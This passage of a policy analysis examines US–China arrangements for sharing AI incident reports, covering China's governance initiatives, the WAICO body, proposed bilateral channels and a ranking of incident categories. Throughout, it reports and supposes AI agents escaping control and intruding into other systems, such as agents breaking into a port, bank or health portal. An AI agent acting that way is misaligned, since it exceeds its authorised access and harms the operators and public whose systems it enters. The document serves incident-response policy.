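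The organisers do not claim that their guests speak freely. Brookings bases its dialogue on mutual interest instead of trust, and Concordia AI notes that Chinese experts' public views are not government policy but help to shape the domestic debate. Edelman was struck to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving too fast for the government to keep up. Chinese experts who stay close to the official position can even be useful to someone designing an incident channel, because their objections indicate what Beijing would refuse.

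All five IDAIS meetings took place in Europe or China, so Chinese participants did not need an American visa or have to make a trip to the United States, which Beijing had reportedly advised against. The Brookings teams also chose to meet in neutral countries. The Safe AI Forum sends people to China between meetings, and its chief executive led a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). These arrangements suit professors who can plan months ahead, but they are too slow for engineers who need to talk on the evening a system fails.

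## China's proposals for world AI bodies

The Chinese government wants all countries to take part in writing the rules for AI. It listed principles in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and practical steps in the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. In July 2026 it founded a permanent body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). All three encourage countries to work together on AI risks, but none appears to require governments to tell each other about incidents.

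### The Initiative and the Action Plan

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) about a month before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, and the United Nations circulated it as a UN document. The Initiative calls on all countries to "enhance information exchange and technological cooperation on the governance of AI". This wording is broad enough that a regulator could satisfy it by sending its draft rules to a colleague abroad.

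The Initiative is a little more specific about testing. It proposes testing AI systems according to their risk, with different controls for each risk level so that the authorities can respond quickly. It also says developers should build systems that people can review, monitor and trace, which would help anyone investigating an accident. But it does not say who would run the tests, who would see the results, or what would count as an emergency. On misuse, it asks countries to work together against terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational criminal gangs, much the same groups that Treasury Secretary Bessent mentioned in 2026.

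The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, comes closer to addressing incidents. The tenth of its 13 points says countries should promote "the sharing of information" about AI safety risks and threats and develop an emergency response to them. They should also build a system for testing AI and explore ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse.

Two other points are less relevant to incident exchange than they sound. The sixth proposes a global platform for sharing training data. The twelfth proposes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept another's tests. China lists this among ways to help developing countries, so its main effect might be to let a country such as Laos rely on tests done in China. The United States would be unlikely to accept Chinese results on the same terms.

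The tenth of the 13 points is not concrete enough to act on, because it doesn't specify which foreign office a Chinese official should contact, how soon, or about what. Liu (2025) nevertheless calls the 13 points "concrete measures" in *A new paradigm*, a China Daily commentary.

### How WAICO is set up

China proposed WAICO in July 2025 and said it was "tentatively considering" Shanghai as the seat, according to Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon also joined, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*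 (2026). No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the founders at that signing, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). Xinhua reported that the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November.

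WAICO may not yet exist in law. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, before any other country (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)). The Russian news agency Tatar-inform reports that Russia's government has also accepted it and told its foreign ministry to notify China. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. The members have already held a first meeting in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

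One of WAICO's four stated purposes is to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts". Its functions, as Magliveras lists them, are mostly about something else:

- matching suppliers and buyers of AI among the members
- helping members build up their AI skills
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing best practices
- joint science and open-source software
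- supporting the UN's work on AI
- cooperating with other international organisations

An office for receiving incident reports would not clearly fit any of these. The agreement also limits WAICO to civilian AI, so it would not cover military failures.

The members could still create such an office. WAICO has a Secretariat and a Council on which every member sits. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies and tries to decide by consensus. If it cannot, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision. In the early months, if only three countries had ratified, two could hold a valid meeting, so China and one partner could settle WAICO's first rules. Magliveras worries that this would turn an international organisation into a bilateral arrangement.

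The table compares the three projects. The WAICO column follows Magliveras's account.

| | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | WAICO agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | On the governance of AI | On safety risks and threats | Best practices |
| Testing | Tests based on risk level | A testing system; mutual recognition of assessments | No testing function |
| Emergency response | "Rapid and effective response", without details | Countries should develop it | No emergency function |
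| Who reports an incident, to whom, and how soon | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### China's case for rules made by all

China argues in the Initiative that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and that developing countries need more say in how the world governs it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a similar argument in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern the technology and that every nation needed to take part.

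In the Action Plan, China calls the United Nations "the main channel" for this work. Some Chinese scientists agree for safety reasons. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that the United Nations must play a central role in setting up a framework for AI.

China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries, and counts technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" among the causes of division. Its main complaint is about American chip controls. In July 2026, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Xu (2025), a commentator for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presents WAICO as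 an answer to "deepening fractures" in world technology.

This reasoning applies well to incidents. An escaped agent can do harm in any country with an internet connection, and OpenAI had to inform more than 100 organisations worldwide about what its agents had done. A ministry in a poor country may have nobody watching its network at night, so it needs the warning more than a large American or Chinese bank does, but it would get none if the United States and China told only each other.

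The argument for working through the United Nations fits WAICO less well. In 2023 China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution for AI. WAICO, which China later founded, is independent of the UN, although China says it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China Economic Review, relaying the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. The UN has 193 members, about five times as many as WAICO, and has its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. China can answer that any state may apply to join WAICO and that Guterres called it a "natural development" of the Initiative. Magliveras doubts that the UN's work can produce binding rules, and thinks this makes a body like WAICO more important.

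### The American case against

President Trump said at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC) in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His administration had held this position since at least September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

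Two American fears are that world bodies would slow American companies down and that they would spread Chinese standards. Both appear in Trump's AI Action Plan, which says that international bodies have favoured burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The White House published the plan three days before China published its own, under almost the same name.

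Some independent analysts share the second fear. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, regards WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way of "pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning its models, chips and software. WAICO's functions lend her view some support, since aligning technical standards and matching buyers with suppliers would both help Chinese exporters. She also notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies have not been very successful, and wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she concludes that WAICO is gaining ground.

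These objections are much stronger against common rules than against common reports. If WAICO's members required every model to pass a test written in Shanghai, an American developer might lose months or give up the market. Reporting that an AI agent has broken into a port would not delay any product. Common technical standards for these reports could even help American companies, because a developer that had to warn victims in 20 countries could fill in one form instead of 20.

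Trump's speech at APEC also did not reject all cooperation. He said that superintelligence had harmful elements that needed careful management, and he had already accepted the bilateral channel. Xi asked him that day to coordinate on AI safety, and at the wider summit called for closer cooperation on AI and cross-border data flows, as Sputnik reported. The two presidents therefore disagree about who should make global rules, but both are willing to discuss incidents with each other.

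### What WAICO could learn about American models

A body that the United States has not joined could still receive information about American models from countries where they do damage. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing breaks into the computers of a port in Indonesia, a WAICO member. The port would know the time of the intrusion, the files affected and the internet addresses used. Indonesia could give this information to WAICO the same day without asking Washington, and other members could block the addresses.

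Indonesia could not explain why the agent did it, or perhaps even which company was testing it. Like Services Australia, it might not notice the breach until the developer told it. WAICO would therefore often depend on what American developers chose to tell their victims. If several victims were in member countries, their governments could compare the messages and see a pattern that no single victim could. American companies might respond by writing vaguer messages, which would leave the victims worse off.

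WAICO's members could also read what American developers publish and test American open-weight models, but they would still need the developer or the US government to explain a failure in a closed model.

The United States also gives up a possible source of information by staying out of WAICO. If Schaefer is right about where WAICO's members will buy their technology, Chinese models will do a growing share of the work in their hospitals, ports and ministries, and many failures of those models will first appear there. CAISI can test GLM-5.2 in its own laboratory, but it cannot observe how an agent built on the model manages appointments at an Ethiopian hospital. If the hospital reported a failure to WAICO, the United States, as a non-member, might never hear of it. But the Ethiopian government might keep the failure quiet to avoid embarrassing China, WAICO's host, particularly if China was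 training Ethiopian engineers.

In an article for the People's Daily shortly before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The same report describes WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, Trump's project for keeping AI and chip supply chains secure from China.

The Council would have to approve an American application, and the United States would then have one vote among about 39. Discussions would probably be political as well as technical. At the first meeting, Iran's delegate said that the United States and Israel had used AI in their war against his country and that this had led to the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in Minab, although the subject falls outside WAICO's civilian mandate. An American official who reported a civilian accident at such a meeting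 could expect other delegates to use it against the United States.

### What China has offered

None of the three projects commits China to supplying data about its own incidents. In his July speech, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but the only warning system he offered was MAZU, which uses AI to warn of dangerous weather. China will give 30 countries access to it. China will also provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and develop centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League.

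The planning commission and other departments issued a plan for AI cooperation on the same day. It has measures in eight areas, including better training data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Developing countries have asked for these things, and it would be unfair to blame China for answering their requests first. But a place on a training course would not help an engineer find out that an AI agent from Hangzhou is inside her network.

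Chinese leaders seem to take the risks more seriously than they used to. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's collection that the July speech contains Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. She cautions that he may not mean the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points out that leaders used to put safety near the end of their speeches, if they mentioned it at all. She attributes the change partly to progress, since developers with models close to the world's best have to deal with their dangers, and partly to a wish to reassure foreign customers.

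Chinese organisations must file reports of serious cyber incidents, so Beijing already has material it could share. The Cyberspace Administration could count the incidents that involved an AI agent and give WAICO's members an annual total, broken down by type of victim and type of failure, without naming companies. This would be a small disclosure, but it would support China's call for sharing information more than another speech would, and the United States could read it too.

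### WAICO beside the bilateral channel

The two projects need not compete for the same officials, since foreign minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads the talks with Bessent. But they would probably draw on the same small group of Chinese technical experts, and engineers writing standards for 38 countries would have less time to respond to Washington.

China's objection to exclusive groups is in principle at odds with its agreement to a private channel with the United States, the one country ahead of it in AI. A WAICO member could fairly ask why it should learn of an American accident from the newspapers when Beijing learned of it that night. Chinese officials can reasonably answer that two duty officers can finish a call before a council of 38 can schedule a meeting.

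The harder problem is that Chinese officials might pass what the United States sends them, such as the traces of an escaped agent, to WAICO, whose members include Russia and Iran. American agencies would then withhold anything they did not want Russia to read. Intelligence services usually handle this risk by forbidding the receiver to pass on a message without the sender's consent. The two governments could adopt the same rule for their channel and let the sender mark each line of a notice "China only" or "may be shared". A description of the harm and the advice to victims could go to everyone. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, the advice to replace access tokens would have been as useful to people in Indonesia as to people in China.

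The nuclear powers have long combined bilateral and worldwide arrangements. Washington and Moscow kept their hotline and also joined the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Under the convention, a country whose accident may send dangerous radiation across a border must promptly tell the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The convention works as a worldwide system because the rivals with the most reactors belong to it. WAICO includes only one of the two leading AI powers, and Trump has ruled out global regulation, so it cannot become a comparable system for AI soon.

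The Council could still help its own members share some incident information. It could agree on a one-page incident form and a list of 24-hour contact points, and invite non-members to use both. The United States could then warn Indonesia or Brazil about an American AI agent without joining the Council. China could go first by promising to tell any member within a day of learning that a system under test in China had entered that member's networks.

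## Published designs for a channel and the categories they would cover

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to an incident channel but published no design for it. Outside experts have proposed designs since the Beijing summit in May. The fullest comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, where Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing U.S.–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID).

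### The AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

AIRID would have four functions:

- Shared definitions of AI risks and incidents.
- Routine sharing of information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
- Notification procedures, so that a duty officer knows whom to contact and what to send.
- Consultation and review after an incident.

The routine sharing may prove the most valuable, because officials who have exchanged reports for months are more likely to answer each other in an emergency. It would also help them resolve misunderstandings before these cause trouble, for example if American officials count near misses and their Chinese counterparts do not.

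A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee military and non-military subgroups, each with its own lead agencies. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The two governments would introduce the structure in phases. Industry has to take part because the developers hold the evidence, as OpenAI did in July. But American companies would then be taking part alongside Chinese rivals they accuse of distillation, and their lawyers would want to approve everything they shared.

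The main model for AIRID is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the American and Chinese armed forces meet to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The two militaries also used the agreement for post-incident review in September 2001, when they held a special meeting about the collision of a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane near Hainan that April.

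The agreement worked less well in a political crisis. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled the meetings held under it, along with the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. The agreement's meetings did not resume until April 2024. AIRID would handle military AI in the physical world through both forums and the military telephone link, which China did not answer during the balloon incident. Its military half would therefore depend on the channels that Beijing has been quickest to close.

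### From a light channel to a standing dialogue

AIRID is more ambitious than the "lightweight" channel for notification and information sharing that Elmgren and Koh proposed in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published soon after the Beijing summit. Their channel would be voluntary and impose no enforceable commitments. Civilians would run it, because military institutions are especially likely to break off contact when relations sour.

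They also named possible hosts for the channel. The State Department could lead on the American side, with CAISI supplying technical knowledge. State already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms-control notices with Moscow, so it has round-the-clock staff and secure lines. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, or the latter could lead, which would put messages closer to people who understand them. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the actual talks, rather than any of these four bodies.

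AIRID adds military subgroups, seats for industry and a formal review after an incident. Including the armed forces makes sense because an accident with a drone could have serious consequences, and separate subgroups might allow civilian exchanges to continue if Beijing withdrew from the military ones. The review is harder to defend because it would involve disclosing the causes of a failure, which each government most wants to keep secret.

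Elmgren and Koh's earlier plan addresses the fear of leaking secrets more clearly. It would limit the channel to factual, technical information about incidents, excluding attribution, intelligence and wider arguments over AI governance. Because the channel would be voluntary, a sender could also withhold any information it chose.

This answer is only partly convincing. A complete log of an agent's commands is factual and technical but would still be too revealing to send. The sender's real protection is its freedom to withhold details, which also lets a government withhold the whole incident. The proposal to send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" elsewhere is also difficult, because officials would have to decide who was responsible before they knew which channel to use.

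China might also demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best safeguard against this is for both governments to feel roughly equally at risk. As evidence that Beijing feels increasingly at risk, they cite its 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

### How serious an incident would have to be

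Paul Triolo told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to internet resources in either country should trigger a notification, while Kyle Chan set the threshold at serious physical or economic harm. Elmgren and Koh set a higher threshold. Their definition of an incident requires a danger to life or property that calls for "an urgent large-scale response", and it excludes slow problems such as a model's gradual decline.

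The table applies the three thresholds to invented incidents in China, each caused by an American company's agent.

| Incident | Triolo | Chan | Elmgren and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads non-public files on a health agency's website | Notify | No | No |
| It alters 300 container bookings at Ningbo | Notify | Probably not | No |
| It shuts down one hospital's computers for a day | Notify | Notify | Perhaps |
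| It stops payments at several large banks | Notify | Notify | Notify |

Melanie Sisson suggests that both leaders should hear quickly about anything involving nuclear command or similarly critical systems. Her suggestion concerns who receives the message, so the governments could combine it with any of these thresholds.

The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would not have met the highest threshold, and the attack on Hugging Face probably would not have either, although these incidents are the year's best arguments for having a channel. Elmgren and Koh's plan leaves some room for smaller events because it has three tiers, based on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Washington and Beijing could use Triolo's threshold for a short written notice and reserve telephone calls for incidents that meet the highest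 threshold. A duty officer in Beijing would then not need to alert a minister at night to an incident involving 300 bookings.

### Safety work in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment proposes an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own systems safer because it thinks that serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two would then tell each other about emerging threats and about good ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities.

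Sheehan rules out bargaining, in particular any deal that trades more Chinese work on safety for looser US chip controls. He argues that a government that takes up safety as a grudging concession will do it badly, and that Washington should walk away if chips are all Beijing wants to discuss. This approach suits an incident channel rather well, because if Beijing had accepted a duty to notify in exchange for chips, a new chip rule would give it an excuse to stop.

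He also separates confidence from trust. An American official cannot check a Chinese official's claim to be testing for some danger, but a few follow-up questions will usually show whether anyone in Beijing has thought hard about the danger. Similar questions would help after an incident, because someone who can explain why a containment measure should work has probably looked into the failure, even if the American cannot inspect the laboratory.

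Sharing testing methods is riskier than sharing news of an accident. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. But nobody can measure those percentages in advance, and they may change. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. It also notes that research into how models work internally, which many people pursue for safety, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Such designs particularly help Chinese developers, who are short of chips.

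MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, adopt Sheehan's idea and supply a short agenda:

- AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks.
- AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use.
- Unreliable AI, such as a model that writes defective code or gives mistaken advice, where the result could be catastrophic for critical infrastructure.

The last item is a useful addition, since talks focused on terrorists and gangs could easily overlook a badly advised grid operator. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls, pressure on China to restrict its open models, and Chinese access to the best American models. But they think the two sides could work together on making open models more secure, which remains an unsolved technical problem.

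Two other proposals deal with what to do while relations are poor. A RAND paper, summarized in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), offers five lines of effort for keeping future cooperation possible, on the premise that having the option serves American interests. Washington could apply this approach by drafting an incident form and training duty officers now, even if it did not expect to use them soon. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* calls for doing more immediately, including agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and sharing some AI research.

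Chinese experts have noticed that all these proposals are American. Tsinghua CISS has published a complaint that Beijing has not set out a clear public agenda for the talks, so the United States is shaping many of the proposed items. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange information on incident reporting and testing methods, but Concordia AI quotes her as saying that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines. An American team might therefore get a better reception if it brought a list of questions rather than a finished AIRID charter. It could also start from a Chinese text, such as version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the Asia Society recommends as a reference document because it grades risks and covers both misuse and loss of control.

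### Too few people with both knowledge and authority

The Asia Society's own analysis focuses more on who could act on the discussions than on what they should cover. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test a frontier model are not the people who can give orders. It accepts that distrust and rivalry are fundamental, but argues that thin bureaucracies can prevent cooperation even when both leaders want it.

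CAISI is its main American example. The centre knows more about frontier models than any other part of the government, but it depends on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release. The centre's position is also precarious. In April the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations, though its report on GLM-5.2 followed in July. The NSA has far more influence in Washington, but an intelligence agency is an odd choice to open talks with Beijing. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, but it is not responsible for diplomacy.

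In China, by contrast, the Cyberspace Administration can demand answers from companies, and its threat assessments probably reach the top leadership quickly through Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. But China has no government body whose main task is to evaluate frontier models. Several members of CnAISDA test models, but the network itself does not. CAISI's officials have also had little serious contact with China's safety researchers, so they would meet many of their counterparts for the first time.

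The Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least one to two years to build a workable set of arrangements. That seems realistic for agreeing on which abilities are dangerous or for reviewing the cause of an accident, but a first notice needs much less preparation. If an American AI agent is inside a Chinese bank, the officer on duty has to know that the developer has confirmed it, which bank it is and whom to contact, but not how to evaluate the model. She also needs standing permission to send the message, which thin bureaucracies are bad at giving because six agencies may each want to approve the message first.

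### Why some experts expect very little

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. VOA reports that he told a panel the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On that view, better drafting would not help much, because a country that hopes to overtake its rival will not accept limits or expose its weaknesses, and the leader has little wish to help a rival so close behind. McGuire does not oppose agreements in principle. In an earlier article, which MacCarthy and Schonander quote, he wanted the talks to aim for some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

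Past crises give further reason to doubt that a channel would work. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after the Hainan collision. The military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice of a call. Kimmel favours talks but sets out the case that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing. A dialogue gives them something to put in a summit statement, makes each side look responsible, and can delay binding rules. Official language can also mislead, since when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he might mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners.

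American policy has been moving in a similar direction. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that policy-level cooperation has collapsed, and considers Washington's renaming of its "safety" institutions a real change of direction. It contrasts safety, which implies a danger that both countries face, with security, which implies an advantage for one of them. An official who thinks in terms of security would therefore see a Chinese failure as an opportunity.

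A skeptic could even argue that a voluntary channel would be worse than none. If Beijing sent nothing for the first year, some officials in Washington would take the silence as a sign that Chinese laboratories had matters under control, and might relax their own watch on Chinese networks. Meanwhile, the United States, whose companies publish a good deal anyway, would have sent several notices and learned nothing in return.

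Much of this argument is right, and it counts heavily against AIRID's post-incident reviews, but it is less persuasive against a bare notice. The presidents have already agreed to the channel, so writing a form and naming duty officers would require no new concession from either. McGuire himself thinks talks could build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks. An empty channel would mislead American officials only if they believed it, and they can keep watching Chinese networks as they do now. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term aim is just a conversation about how each side sees the risks and what it can do at home.

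### What rivals can discuss safely

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to judge a topic before anyone discusses it. They ask whether joint work on it could do any of four things:

- push forward the abilities of the most advanced models anywhere;
- help a rival gain on the leader;
- expose other secrets, such as how a country's power grid works;
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

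They apply this test to four fields, by argument rather than experiment. They judge verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) and protocols (agreed procedures) easier to share than computing infrastructure or evaluation methods. Incident standards fall under protocols. When two governments write down a common definition of an incident and decide who should hear about which kinds, they are mostly recording what both already know.

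A blank form therefore passes the test, but a completed one contains new information. A notice that an agent has altered bookings at Ningbo would still do fairly well on all four questions, as long as it left out any flaw that the port had not fixed. A full account of the agent's training might fail the first two. The governments would therefore have to apply the test to each field on the form. Bucknall and colleagues describe a useful precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much a visitor could see. An incident form with fixed fields and a length limit would limit disclosure in much the same way.

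The definition of an incident can favour one side. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies use standard-setting to advance their own interests, though they regard Chinese misuse of the process as the exception. For a US–China channel, Washington might prefer a definition that left out hijacked agents, and Beijing might want one that covered harm to public opinion, under which a chatbot's political answers could count as incidents.

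Siddiqui and colleagues tried to measure how much the two countries already agree on. They compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, coded 430 quotations by the risks described and the remedies proposed, and graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. Concern about unreliable systems appears in both sets, for example, which supports the last item on the Brookings list. The overlap on disclosing information, however, was weak.

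That is discouraging for a channel whose purpose is disclosure, but it does not prove that either government would refuse. Two countries can both want reports and still write very different rules about them. Most of the documents also predate agents that could break into computer systems, and the sample includes company promises as well as laws.

Experience of past talks suggests less room for progress than the documents do. Kimmel asked former American officials about his twelve topics, and they saw little chance of progress on most of them. He also asked six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety, who were more hopeful about almost all of the topics. Both groups thought the topics important. When Kimmel combined feasibility and importance, the leading topics were AI help with weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. He asked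 too few people to settle the order, but the difference in optimism between those who have negotiated with Beijing and those who have not still matters.

### Six categories in order

The table ranks categories of incident rather than subjects for discussion, because a topic can suit a seminar without suiting an urgent message. The scores and ranking are the author's own judgement and do not come from any of the proposals. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a higher score always favours exchange, so a 5 under "What it reveals" means that a notice would give away almost nothing.

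| Category | Shared danger | What it reveals | Ease of attribution | Use to the receiver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's intrusion into the other country's systems | 4: developers in both countries build agents that can get loose | 4: the effects are on the receiver's own machines | 4: the developer's logs identify the agent, once somebody looks | 5: the victim may not have noticed | 17 |
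| Flaws in open-weight models | 4: companies in both countries run the same models | 4: anyone can study the weights, but a working attack helps criminals | 5: anyone can repeat the test | 3: users can install a safer version, but old copies remain | 16 |
| Non-state misuse | 5: gangs and terrorists threaten both | 4: the notice can leave out how the model works | 2: the hackers may work for a state | 4: victims can block the attackers until they change their methods | 15 |
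| Accidents in critical infrastructure | 4: both countries depend on banks, grids and hospitals that use similar software | 2: the details show an attacker where to strike | 3: an AI fault can look like any other fault | 4: operators elsewhere can check similar systems | 13 |
| Failures seen only in testing | 4: other developers' models may behave the same way | 1: they show an unreleased model's abilities and the laboratory's defences | 4: the developer knows which model it was but may misread the reason | 3: other laboratories learn what to look for, but not how to fix it | 12 |
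| Military or intelligence failures | 5: a misread accident could start a war | 1: the details expose weapons or spying | 2: the receiver may recognise the drone but cannot know the intention | 3: the message helps only if the receiver believes it | 11 |

The ranking does not depend much on how the scores are combined. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them keeps the same order but widens the gaps. Counting disclosure twice also keeps the order, and changes the gaps less. Counting shared danger twice would tie misuse with flaws in open-weight models, and military failures with failures in testing.

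Putting intrusions first goes somewhat against the view of the Asia Society, which considers cyber operations especially sensitive between the two countries and thinks weapons of mass destruction may be an easier early subject. That concern is sound for a general discussion of hacking, in which each side would suspect the other of collecting techniques. But a notice about an escaped agent concerns one event, which the sender did not intend and the receiver's engineers need to clean up. The score for attribution would fall to 1 or 2 if the receiver suspected that the "escaped" agent was really a spy's tool. A sender could reduce that suspicion by sending the notice before the victim complained.

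Flaws in open-weight models come second, but an official channel is less necessary for them than for any other category, because either government can already test the models and publish the results.

Non-state misuse would tie with military failures for first place if the ranking were based on danger alone, and Kimmel's experts rated it highly as a subject for talks. It ranks third here because a sender often cannot tell a criminal gang from a foreign intelligence service. Notices that name no culprit partly avoid this problem. A biological case would also score lower on disclosure unless the sender kept to an agreed list of materials.

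The infrastructure score averages two different cases. If an American bank's AI system sends faulty orders to a market in Shanghai, the Chinese exchange can already see the effects and badly needs to know the source, so this case belongs near the top of the table. If an AI system blacks out part of Ohio, engineers in Sichuan might learn something from it, but the American operator would be revealing weaknesses in its grid to a foreign government.

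Testing failures would score higher if the governments shared them as statistics. An annual count by type, with no names, might score 3 on disclosure and only 2 on usefulness to the receiver, for a total of 13, the same as infrastructure. The governments could exchange the count at a routine meeting, so they would not need an urgent channel for it.

Military failures rank last in the table, even though they could do as much damage as any other category. A short message about one failure can be much safer to share than the category as a whole. For example, the United States could tell Beijing, "The drone over Hainan is ours, it is off course, and nobody ordered it there." Beijing would learn almost nothing about the drone that its radar had not already shown, so the message might score 4 on disclosure, for a total of 14. The military telephone link would be the natural way to send it, if the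 Chinese side answered and the Americans did not have to book the call two days ahead.
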